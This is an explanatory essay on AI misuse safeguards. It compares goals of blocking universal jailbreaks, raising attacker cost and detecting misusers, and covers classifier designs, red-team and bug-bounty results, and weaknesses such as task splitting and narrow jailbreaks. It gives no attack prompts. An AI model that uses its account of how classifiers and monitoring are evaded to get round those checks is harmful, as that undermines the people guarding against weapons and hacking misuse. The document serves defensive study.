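# Blocking Universal Jailbreaks, Raising Attacker Cost and Detecting Misusers: Three Goals for AI Misuse Safeguards

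## What are the three goals, and how do they differ?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, answer science questions and write working software. Those abilities help chemists and network engineers, but they can also help someone make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Companies that offer the models therefore add misuse safeguards, measures meant to stop users from getting dangerous help. The most basic safeguard is training the model to refuse. Some users get dangerous help anyway by using a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards.

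Training models to refuse dangerous requests was not enough on its own. According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), widely known jailbreaks could get past the refusals of most AI models of the time. Some developers have since added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read prompts or answers and block or flag the dangerous ones. To test the model and classifiers together, a developer has people attack them, which is called red-teaming. The attackers may be employees, contractors, or outsiders in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for reporting weaknesses.

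Most of this work concerns mass-casualty weapons and offensive hacking. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Leaderboard* that developers have put the most effort into safeguards against biological weapons and hacking. They work with FAR.AI, an independent non-profit that tests companies' models. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), uses the same two examples of misuse in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

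Hacking is the harder of the two to restrict, because defenders do much of what attackers do. In July 2026 Anthropic published a list of what the classifiers on its model Claude Fable 5 should block. They should always block ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. They should also block penetration tests (hired break-ins that show a client its weak spots) and the writing of exploits (code that uses a software flaw to break in). Security professionals do both every day, and Anthropic blocks them only until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust. The classifiers are supposed to allow debugging and installing patches.

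### Three tests a safeguard can pass or fail

A company can aim its safeguards at the method, at the price of an answer or at the person asking.

The blocking goal is that no single jailbreak unlocks most of a domain. A jailbreak that does so is universal, while one that works on only one request or a few similar ones is narrow. Testers define "most" differently. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic gave red-teamers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if it drew detailed answers to all ten. In May 2025, three months later, Anthropic wrote of "the majority of questions within a domain" and added that the answers must keep most of the model's accuracy and detail. Timm and colleagues at FAR.AI set the threshold at 75% of 72 test requests. A method that works on 45 of the 72 would thus be universal by Anthropic's May wording but not by FAR.AI's threshold.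 Any report that testers found no universal jailbreak should therefore state the threshold they used.

Testing can also show that a safeguard fails the blocking goal, by finding one universal jailbreak, but it can't show that the safeguard meets it. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tried 1,500 combinations of common techniques on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found no universal jailbreak, but they did not test methods that adapt to the model's replies. On 3 August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reported in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that a universal jailbreak had gotten the same model to help with cyberattacks. Gleave co-wrote both pieces, which do not contradict each other because the July result covered only the attacks that FAR.AI ran.

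The cost goal concerns effort per query, meaning the time, money and skill an attacker spends to get one usable harmful answer. A safeguard passes if that effort comes to more than a given attacker will pay. The fullest account is by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, whose authors include staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk stays under a set limit. Theirs has a red team work through a list of harmful requests while the developer records how many hours each member has spent once *r* of the requests have gone through. They call this cumulative time *E*(*r*). If an attacker would put *Q* requests a day to an unguarded model, then

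*p*<sub>guarded</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>unguarded</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

where *p* is the chance that the project has succeeded after that much time. The safeguard leaves the route to the weapon as it was and makes it longer. How much harm this prevents depends on a second quantity, the spread of time that real attackers are willing to spend, which Clymer and colleagues would get from expert judgement.

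Whether a safeguard meets the goal of raising attacker cost depends on the attacker. Clymer and colleagues specify a novice, someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. A safeguard that is sufficient against that person may fail against a criminal group with paid staff. They also describe a rough check that needs no model, which is whether getting past the safeguards takes more time than the AI's answers would save. If it does, the attacker has no reason to use the AI.

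Under the detection goal, the company must find a misuser and cut that person off before the task is done, so a ban that comes after the attacker's last question is a failure. Account-level detection looks at the pattern of a user's activity over time, so a single harmful answer that slips through need not mean the safeguard has failed. Anthropic described the basic idea in 2025, which is to watch for users who repeatedly trigger the classifiers and investigate them. The monitoring software can be larger and slower than a classifier that has to rule on a prompt while the user waits. In the system that Clymer and colleagues imagine, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then to a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a member of staff reports the user to the authorities.

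### One attacker, forty answers

Suppose an attacker needs 40 answers from a model to finish a weapon. The number is invented, but Anthropic does expect such a project to take "dozens of queries" over weeks or months. The attacker works eight hours a day and will give up after 21 days. With an unguarded model, they would ask four questions a day and finish in ten days.

At a company that has met only the blocking goal, the attacker first tries jailbreaks from the internet, and none of them unlocks the whole domain. The attacker then looks for narrow jailbreaks. If each takes half an hour to find and unlocks the answers to two questions, finding twenty takes ten hours, and the attacker has all 40 answers on the twelfth day. The safeguard has passed its test because no single method unlocked much, but it has delayed the weapon by little more than a day. If each narrow jailbreak had taken two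 days to find, the attacker would have given up about halfway through. A company can meet the blocking goal in either case, because the goal doesn't specify how long narrow jailbreaks must take to find.

If the company meets the cost goal at five hours of evasion per answer, forty answers take 200 hours of evasion, or 25 working days, on top of the original ten. The attacker quits on day 21 with 24 answers, but someone prepared to spend 35 days gets all forty. The five-hour figure holds only while each question needs fresh work. If eight days of searching would turn up a universal jailbreak, the remaining answers take almost no further evasion, the average drops to 1.6 hours, and the attacker finishes on day 18. If someone else has already found and posted one, the attacker finishes on day ten. A company that cares only about the cost goal therefore still has to worry about universal jailbreaks,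 because they remove almost all the evasion work after the first answer.

The third company leaves jailbreaks easy and relies on detection. Its staff close the account at the end of the fifth day, when the attacker already has 20 answers that they cannot take back. Whether the attacker finishes depends on how hard it is to return. If a new account takes a day to set up and lasts as long as the old one, the attacker finishes on day eleven. If identity checks keep the attacker out for three weeks, the project is over. Clymer and colleagues also treat bans as delays. They would have a separate red team measure how long it takes to get back in, and count that time as part of the effort of evasion. A report to the police is harder to include in this calculation, because an arrested attacker does not come back after a delay.

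All three systems look much weaker against an attacker who needs only four answers. Such an attacker finishes within two days at the first company, in three and a half days at the second, and before anyone has reviewed the account at the third. Clymer and colleagues concede that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm, and Anthropic grants that its protection is lower when an attacker needs only a little guidance. Anthropic thinks such threats are less likely than long projects, but says it is unsure.

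An attacker whom one company stops can also switch to another company's model, as Timm and colleagues point out. In the FAR.AI tests of July 2026, a random search found 63 universal jailbreaks in xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, but none in Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. All three goals describe a single company's product, so meeting any of them protects the world less when another company's equally capable model fails to.

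### Combining the goals

Each system fails in a different place, so a company has good reason to build more than one. Anthropic described such a combination in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* on 12 June 2026, the day a government order over a reported jailbreak led it to withdraw the model. It said it had aimed to make jailbreaks either narrow or, if universal, very expensive to produce, and had added monitoring "to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks". To support this monitoring, it had begun keeping customers' data for 30 days, which it admitted was losing it goodwill.

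"Very expensive" applies to making a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic made no such promise about narrow ones. An attacker could therefore combine twenty easy narrow jailbreaks without the design having failed, and only monitoring would stand in the way. Monitoring may have a good chance of catching this attacker. If each narrow jailbreak takes ten failed attempts, the attacker leaves 200 blocked prompts behind, and that number grows as the classifiers get harder to beat. Someone who arrives with a finished universal jailbreak leaves almost no failed attempts, so the company has to recognise the misuse from the content of the conversations.

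Outside testers confirm that fewer jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 than on earlier models, though some still did. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 previously known jailbreaks worked on Fable 5 on its first day, compared with 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. Hall calls the 11 a minimum because the model was withdrawn before testing was finished. The count doesn't measure how many questions each jailbreak gets the model to answer, so it is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It does mean that the monitoring was needed from the first day.

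### Why perfect resistance is not a goal

No company in this field promises a model that nobody can jailbreak. In February 2025, Anthropic wrote that it knew of no fully robust model of this type in production, more than ten years after researchers first described such attacks. In June 2026, it suspected that no provider could achieve perfect resistance, and it expected that someone would eventually find universal jailbreaks. Developers benefit when less is expected of them, so these statements deserve some suspicion. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave, critics who accuse the companies of playing down the jailbreaks that outsiders report, also write that researchers "consistently find techniques" for getting past the safeguards.

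A second reason, which better classifiers would not remove, is that a defender and a thief may send the same request to look for flaws in a piece of code, differing only in who they are and whose code it is. To block every such request from thieves, a company would have to block defenders as well. Each harmless request that a safeguard stops is a false positive, and Anthropic already accepts many of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably innocent, as a safety margin. After the June order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but this also led to more refusals for ordinary programmers.

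Safeguards need not be perfect, but they must meet a standard that rises with the model's capabilities. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers "were not yet at the standard" that more capable models require, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).

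Anthropic and others compare jailbreaks with software vulnerabilities. No large program is free of flaws, yet people bank online because companies look for the flaws, pay outsiders who report them and fix the worst ones first. This part of the comparison holds. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the National Cyber Security Centre made a similar case in September 2025. They welcomed bug bounties for safeguards but warned, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*, that a bounty programme does not by itself make a model safer.

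Jailbreaks differ from software flaws in how developers can fix them. A software flaw is usually in particular lines of code, and correcting them removes it. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, explains that data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its weaknesses are harder to pin down and may still be easy to exploit. The 67 techniques in FAR.AI's collection alone combine into more than 100 million variants. A developer can retrain a classifier on examples of an attack and variations on them. When Anthropic tried this on its red-teaming data, the share of later attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%. The new classifier took well under an hour to make, but it blocked 21.5% of harmless questions on one set of advanced biology problems, up from 17.9%.

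## Why did companies make universal jailbreaks the main target?

No company can block every jailbreak, so each has to decide which ones matter most. Anthropic did so while interpreting its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards that more capable models need. At "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3), the policy requires safeguards to be robust to "persistent attempts to misuse" a model. In May 2025 Anthropic took this to mean that it should identify the most likely ways AI could help someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and put significant obstacles in their way. It rejected stricter readings, which would have required it to guard against every path to harm or stop every attack, because it judged that the burden would outweigh the benefit. It chose to create these obstacles by making universal jailbreaks hard to get.

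### Long projects need a method that keeps working

The argument for this target starts with an attacker who has a basic education in science or engineering but no expertise in weapons. After consulting the firm Deloitte, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and others, Anthropic concluded that the most worrying projects take weeks to months and that such a person would need a model's help throughout. In its first paper on Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic had said that this help must cover the vast majority of the questions that come up, be detailed enough to act on, and be reliable, because a non-expert can't check the answers. A universal jailbreak provides all of this because it effectively turns a guarded model into an unguarded one.

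A simple model in the same paper shows how much depends on the number of steps. Suppose a weapon takes 50 steps and every one must succeed. With a fully detailed answer the attacker completes a step 95% of the time, and with a half-detailed answer 50% of the time. An unguarded model always gives full answers, so the project succeeds with probability 0.95<sup>50</sup>, or about 8%. For the guarded model, Anthropic used the results of its most successful red-teamer, who had no universal jailbreak but got full answers to six of ten test questions by combining several attacks. It assumed half-detailed answers to the other four. The chance per step is then

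0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the chance for the whole project is 0.77<sup>50</sup>, about two in a million. The safeguard has cut the attacker's chances by a factor of about 36,000. (Anthropic simulated many projects and took the median, which gave about 100,000.)

Anthropic calls this an illustration, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that one failed step ends the project. If the attacker can try each step a second time with the same odds, the chances of success become 88% with the unguarded model and 7% with the guarded one, a 13-fold reduction. Anthropic concedes that real attackers could recover from some errors by asking further questions, so the 13-fold figure may be closer to the truth. The general argument still holds, because gaps in the attacker's information add up over a long project.

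Universal jailbreaks can also spread, because one skilled person can find and post a method that people with no skill can then use. Anthropic considered this the most important threat. It thought an attacker was less likely to find a universal jailbreak alone or buy one on the black market, since the attacker would have to get it well before bounty hunters and hobbyists found the same one.

With its safeguards in place, Anthropic expected a highly effective universal jailbreak to be public on no more than one day in every five to ten, or 36 to 73 days a year. Someone who needs advice over several months would keep losing access, but someone who can save up questions and ask them all on a day when a jailbreak is public would lose very little. The argument therefore depends on questions arising during the work, when an experiment fails or a material turns out to be unavailable.

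### Whether a jailbroken model is still useful

A jailbreak that works on every question is of little use if it ruins the answers. Anthropic therefore focused on blocking "highly effective" universal jailbreaks, which leave most of a model's ability intact, and ran a small trial to measure how much one real jailbreak helped.

The 24 participants had studied science or engineering but had no experience in biology. Each spent up to 16 hours writing a detailed plan for obtaining an infectious virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert red-teamer's jailbreak. People with long experience in biosecurity graded the plans. The group with the unguarded model did significantly better than both other groups. The jailbreak group did not outperform the internet group by a statistically significant margin.

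With eight people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit from the jailbreak. The tool also had technical problems at first, so Anthropic gave the group using it an extra day. Anthropic designed and graded the trial itself. It called the results preliminary and warned against assuming that other jailbreaks damage a model as badly.

A year later, four Anthropic researchers confirmed that warning when they tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice science questions, most of them in biology. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that jailbreaking lowered the small model Claude Haiku 4.5's score by 33.1% on average, but lowered the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6's score by only 7.7% when it was allowed to think at length. The strongest attack, an automated one, lowered Opus 4.6's score by just 2%. It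 also got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past Anthropic's classifiers, depending on the model.

Long practical tasks may be harder for a jailbroken model than multiple-choice questions. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent, Zhu and colleagues measured an average quality loss of 40%. They still recommend that companies stop relying on jailbreaks to make answers worse when arguing that a model is safe. In 2025 Anthropic had cited this loss of quality as one reason an occasional public jailbreak would do limited harm. Without that argument, the company must rely more on keeping universal jailbreaks rare and fixing them quickly.

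### How the verdict depends on the definition

FAR.AI's announcement of its tests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a universal jailbreak as "a reusable key". How a safeguard is judged depends on how many questions a jailbreak must work on to count as universal.

Anthropic's definition of a universal jailbreak has moved from one that works on the "vast majority" of questions in a domain to one that works on the "majority", and its tests have been stricter than either definition. To test the second generation of its classifiers, Anthropic gave red-teamers eight questions about weapons. It had a list of key details for each question, and an answer passed if it contained at least half as many of them as an unguarded model's answer. Anthropic counted an attack as universal only if it passed on all eight questions, and as a "high-risk vulnerability" if it passed on six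 or seven.

A hypothetical jailbreak that gets usable answers to 80% of the questions in a domain would work on about 58 of FAR.AI's 72 requests, which makes it universal by FAR.AI's 75% threshold. It would also meet the May 2025 wording if the answers are good enough, because it works on a majority of questions. On Anthropic's test, it would typically pass six of the eight questions and count only as high-risk. Its chance of passing all eight is 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about one in six. A jailbreak would have to work on about 92% of questions to have an even chance of passing all eight. Real red-teamers do somewhat better than this suggests because they can adjust an attack to the eight questions, but Anthropic's test is still much stricter. A company that reports "no universal jailbreak" on the eight-question test may have seen several attacks that FAR.AI would call universal.

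The way each answer is graded can shift the verdict in the opposite direction. Suppose the list for one question has twelve details and an unguarded model usually gives seven. An answer with four details passes Anthropic's test, because four is more than half of seven. Timm and colleagues require half of the harmful details on their own list, regardless of what an unguarded model would give. An answer would therefore need six of the twelve, and it must also be relevant and comply fully enough with the request. Their automated graders also missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks that human graders recognised.

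A narrow jailbreak can also be enough for an attacker. FAR.AI spread half of its biology requests evenly over six subjects, including viruses, bacteria and toxins. A jailbreak that worked only for toxins would succeed on six of those 36 requests, far below anyone's threshold for a universal jailbreak, but someone who wanted to make a toxin would need no other jailbreak. Whether a jailbreak works on most of a domain is a reasonable test of how badly a safeguard has failed, but an attacker needs answers only to the questions relevant to their own plan.

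### How Constitutional Classifiers work

Anthropic's main defence against universal jailbreaks is a set of classifiers built around a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution. The rules for chemical weapons name harmful subjects, such as purifying restricted chemicals or producing them in larger amounts, and harmless ones, such as school chemistry and common medicines. Without the list of harmless subjects, the classifiers would refuse far too much ordinary chemistry.

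Anthropic then turns the rules into examples. A model that Anthropic has not trained to refuse writes questions and answers on every subject in both lists. Other software translates and rephrases them and combines them with known jailbreaks, and another model invents new attacks. Anthropic mixes in harmless conversations written by contractors. If a new threat appears, staff can edit the rules and generate new examples without collecting them by hand.

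Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. One reads the user's prompt before the model answers. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and, after every token (a word or part of a word), estimates how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. It stops the answer as soon as this estimate passes a set threshold. The user may already have seen something dangerous by then, so Anthropic checked 10,000 answers to attacks and found that the classifier had stopped too late in 1.17% of them.

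In automated tests, the classifiers cut the share of successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased computing costs by 23.7%. These results came from a version that guarded only against chemical weapons and that human red-teamers had not attacked. Red-teamers spent more than 3,000 hours attacking another version without finding a universal jailbreak, but that version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. The first paper therefore showed that one version was very robust and another was practical, but not that a single version could be both.

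Another weakness was that each of the two classifiers checked only half of the conversation. Some attackers obtained answers that looked innocent without the question. In the second generation, published in January 2026, Anthropic replaced both with one "exchange" classifier that evaluates the answer in the context of the question. Red-teamers found fewer than half as many high-risk vulnerabilities per attempt, but the new classifier cost 50% more to run.

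To reduce the cost, Anthropic put a small classifier in front of the large one. The small classifier checks all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to the large one to judge. A false alarm from the small classifier leads only to a closer check, so its threshold for flagging traffic can be low.

The last change was to replace the small classifier with a probe. While a model writes, it computes a great many internal numbers, called activations, which it normally discards. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight learned in training and adds up the results:

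*p* = σ(*W* · *ψ* + *b*)

Here *ψ* stands for the activations at one token, *W* for the weights and *b* for a constant, and σ converts the sum into a probability *p* that the exchange is harmful. Averaging over neighbouring tokens keeps one odd word from setting off an alarm. The probe needs little computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. On an open model with 27 billion parameters, it would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

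In the finished system the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the large classifier, and the decision then rests on both scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 *z*<sub>classifier</sub>

The combination works better than two ordinary classifiers together because the probe tends to make different mistakes. Anthropic compared four systems, beginning with a rebuilt version of the first generation:

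| System | Computing cost of the safeguard (first generation = 100) | Share of live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The finished system saves a lot of computing. According to Anthropic, it adds only about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The company also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but this compares different measurements of different systems. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the rebuilt first generation, and adding the probe raised them slightly. An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets refused. Most people never ask about pathogens or reagents, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the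 separate classifiers did.

Red-teamers found no universal jailbreak in the finished system in about 1,700 hours. Experts outside the bounty programme had found universal jailbreaks in the version with a small classifier in front, using automated tools and considerable effort.

### OpenAI's broader target

OpenAI bases its target on the risk that remains after all its safeguards. Severe harm, in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, includes an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, if a model contributed materially to it. OpenAI will not release a model if the remaining risk, judged by the likelihood and size of the harm, is above an acceptable level. The methods in the framework's section on mitigations include monitoring, human review and investigations after release, but the section sets no threshold for jailbreaks. In its *Preparedness Framework*,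 OpenAI also promises not to deploy its more dangerous models until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

OpenAI's target covers everything that affects an attacker's chances, including bans and the cost of each answer, but outsiders can hardly tell when OpenAI has missed it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for misuse safeguards. Anthropic's target covers less, but a single universal jailbreak is enough to show that Anthropic has missed it.

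In practice, the two companies' work overlaps. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's search for universal jailbreaks, Davies describes working with Anthropic, and with OpenAI on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. Like Anthropic, OpenAI uses classifiers in two stages, although Anthropic notes that OpenAI's first stage checks only whether a conversation concerns a dangerous topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. FAR.AI also applies the universal jailbreak standard to Google's and xAI's models, so they now have public scores on it regardless of the companies' own targets.

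### Where the argument is weaker

An attacker who needs only a few answers has no use for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic "provisionally excluded" short projects from its main analysis, but admitted it had no confident view on whether to worry about a novice who quickly gets a good plan from the model and then carries it out alone. The virus trial gives some reason to worry about this, because the unguarded model improved novices' plans within two days. Making a virus still takes much more than a plan, and Anthropic expects that people who spend months on a project will gain far more from continued advice. It also says its classifiers block dangerous content whether someone asks once or fifty times. Before release, they caught all the material from one of its earlier trials on planning a biological attack, though that test only shows what happens when someone asks openly.

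A patient attacker might also avoid jailbreaks altogether by splitting the task into questions that each look harmless. Anthropic considers this unlikely to work because it designed the classifiers to block harmful requests disguised as innocent questions. Some evidence supports this. The ASL-3 classifiers blocked 64.6% of the questions, or the model's answers to them, in a public test of weapons-related knowledge, and 72.3% in a test of practical virology. Neither test contains the most dangerous questions, so the classifiers evidently cover much of the surrounding science. But a company that extends its classifiers further into ordinary virology to catch split-up tasks will also turn away more virologists.

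Results from red-teaming are harder to interpret. In the first study of the classifiers, Anthropic found that rewording harmful questions as harmless ones was among the most successful strategies. It concluded that the red-teamers had mostly exploited the grading, since many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than those of an unguarded model. That may well be right, but it means that the score could not reliably separate real help from general knowledge, and the splitting objection depends on that distinction.

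FAR.AI's tests, by design, don't measure whether a model would help an attacker who splits a task into innocent-sounding requests. Timm and colleagues had experts check whether each of their more technical requests could be made to sound innocent without changing its content, and they revised those that could. This makes the jailbreak results clearer, because nobody can dismiss the successes as ordinary chemistry. But it also removes the requests that an attacker who splits tasks would send, and a model with no universal jailbreaks could still answer all of them.

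The best reply is that splitting a task well requires knowing what the parts are, which of them sound harmless and how to combine the answers. The novice in Anthropic's argument lacks both that knowledge and the expertise to notice a wrong answer. A trained biologist has both but needs less help to begin with, so splitting matters most for people in between, who know enough to plan the work but not enough to do it unaided. The classifiers can do little about someone who spreads the parts over separate conversations, because they assess each exchange only in the context of its own conversation.

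Hacking fits the argument least well. A weapon-maker must get through a long series of steps, but a hacker may need only one working exploit, which can be reused without asking the model anything more. The share of the domain a jailbreak covers is therefore a poor guide to the damage it can do. FAR.AI's 72 hacking requests cover malware, network intrusion, stolen passwords and other subjects, and a jailbreak that worked on only one of these would count as narrow even if it was all a criminal gang needed.

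The other difficulty is that attack and defence overlap. Blocking universal jailbreaks assumes there are answers the model should refuse to nearly everyone. Hacking has fewer such answers than biology, and people disagree about which ones they are.

The security experts who reviewed FAR.AI's technical hacking requests agreed that they were clearly meant for misuse, or suggested changes that would make them so. There was less agreement about the requests on chemistry and explosives, where legitimate industrial uses are common. A company can therefore apply the universal standard to a core of hacking requests, such as those for ransomware, but for the many others it has to find out who is asking.

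## What have bug bounties shown?

Anthropic and OpenAI have offered outsiders money for universal jailbreaks. Much of the public evidence on how long it takes to beat the classifiers comes from these bounties, although the companies chose the questions, set the prizes and judged the entries.

### Anthropic's programmes

The first bounty tested the prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. It ran for two months and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 183 people as active, meaning they sent at least 15 prompts and triggered the classifiers at least three times. They spent 3,000 hours, or about 16 hours each, without finding a universal jailbreak.

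In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online for a week and let anyone attack it. Visitors had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and they could see from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough. There was no prize until the third day, when Anthropic offered $10,000 to the first person to succeed on all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

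Nearly 14,000 people tried Anthropic's eight-level jailbreaking challenge. Only 339 got past the first question, and they account for about 3,700 of the more than 10,000 hours that visitors spent. Nobody cleared all eight levels in the first five days, but four people did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks universal and another borderline, partly because it needed substantial changes from question to question. The company paid the four a total of $55,000.

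Anthropic then offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as announced in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*. The first row of the table below is for the same model and probably contains the results. The table comes from the paper on the second generation of classifiers and covers the four systems whose costs and refusal rates the previous section compared. Its "high-risk" column includes the universal attacks.

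| System under attack | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small classifier, then large | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe, then probe and large classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Anthropic's summary for general readers mentions only one universal jailbreak against the first generation, evidently the one from the public challenge. The paper reports four more, all against a rebuilt version of that generation. The people who found these four said they needed 27 hours on average. The only universal jailbreak against the single exchange classifier took 100 hours.

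Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the finished system, in the last row, and found one high-risk attack, which took 30 hours. That is the lowest rate of the four, but the numbers are too small to prove that the system is the most robust. At the oldest system's rate of four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts, the 198,000 attempts on the finished system would produce about 1.1 on average, and none about one time in three. The count of high-risk attacks is only slightly better evidence, because if the two systems were equally robust, luck alone would make the finished one look this much better about 15% of the time.

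The evidence for the exchange classifier itself is stronger. The three systems that evaluate each answer together with its question had 8 high-risk attacks in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the system that does not. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

Anthropic also changed the test for the last two systems, which makes the rows harder to compare. It replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and showed participants the old questions with their grading criteria. Anthropic found that seeing the old questions and criteria improved the submissions, so attackers of the newer systems were better prepared in at least that respect.

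Before releasing Claude Fable 5 in 2026, Anthropic ran another bounty of about 1,000 hours. In June it said nobody had found a universal jailbreak in the model. It opened a further bounty after the model returned.

### OpenAI's programmes

OpenAI's bounties for universal jailbreaks concern biology. Its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) set the pattern in July 2025. It covered ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that carries out tasks on the web. OpenAI vetted applicants, who needed a background in red-teaming, security, or chemical or biological risk. It offered $25,000 to the first person who got answers to all ten questions with a single prompt entered in a fresh chat, and $10,000 to the first team that did so with several prompts.

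OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) kept the prizes and the ten questions but added the condition that the prompt must not set off moderation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) was easier to win in one way, because it asked only five questions. A jailbreak that works on 80% of questions is about three times as likely to succeed on all five as on all ten. The terms no longer promised a fixed sum for using several prompts and left partial awards to OpenAI's discretion. According to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*, the contest covered the model only in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's application for programmers.

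In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this contest into a permanent private programme, beginning with GPT-5.6, and doubled the reward to $50,000. The announcement does not mention whether anyone had won the earlier prizes. OpenAI may have raised the reward because nobody had claimed it, or because it wanted better attackers for a more capable model. Participants can't clear this up publicly because they sign a confidentiality agreement. The 2025 terms covered every prompt, answer and finding, so someone who tried for 200 hours and failed could not publish that result.

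OpenAI has published more about its other tests. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the model's safety document, OpenAI reported using more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, or about 80 years on a single chip, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. According to the security vendor Penligent, the same card records that UK AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round before launch. If so, human testers still found jailbreaks that the automatic search had missed.

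OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the later GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requests that get past the model still have to get past the classifiers. The higher refusal rate is good evidence that the new training works against known kinds of attack, but this test can't replace a bounty, whose participants look for attacks the developer hasn't thought of.

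### What finding nothing proves

A bounty without a universal jailbreak is evidence that such jailbreaks are hard to find, and simple statistics show how hard. Suppose a find takes *m* hours of red-teaming on average, and that every hour is as likely to produce one as any other. The chance that *T* hours produce nothing is then

e<sup>−*T*/*m*</sup>

which falls to 5% when *T* is three times *m*. After *T* hours without a find, one can therefore say with 95% confidence that the average is above *T*/3. For the 1,700 hours on the finished Constitutional Classifiers, this gives about 570 hours. The prototype's 3,000 hours give 1,000, and the 1,000 hours on Fable 5 give about 330.

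All of these are minimums, and the true averages may be far higher. Still, finding none in 1,700 hours only supports an average of at least about a third of that, which is less than most readers would assume. The public challenge supports a higher minimum, even though somebody did find one. A single find in *T* hours puts the average above about *T*/4.7, which for 3,700 hours is 780. This minimum is higher than the one for the finished system, which nobody beat, because skilled people spent more than twice as long attacking the version in the challenge.

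An attacker can also succeed well before the 570-hour average. On the same assumption, an attacker who tries for a 40-hour week has a 7% chance of succeeding. If twenty people each try for a week, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 75%, and that person can post the method for the others to use.

The assumption that every hour counts equally is also doubtful, mainly because people differ in skill. Participants made 695,000 attempts on the oldest system in the table, which would have taken about 6,100 hours at the later campaign's pace of about 114 attempts an hour. That is about 1,500 hours of everyone's combined work for each universal jailbreak, yet the people who found them reported 27 hours. A few participants evidently succeeded quickly while most would never have succeeded, so an average over everyone doesn't describe either group.

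Attackers as skilled as the winners matter more than the average participant, but Anthropic has not said how many of the 1,700 hours came from people that skilled. If the share was 5%, a figure chosen only for illustration, these experts spent 85 hours on the finished system, and their failure shows only that an expert needs more than 28 hours on average.

This worry is real, because outside experts beat the system with a small classifier in front of a large one, while bounty participants failed to in 569,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and UK AISI found in an earlier design. The jailbreak led the company to rework its safeguards instead of just patching that vulnerability.

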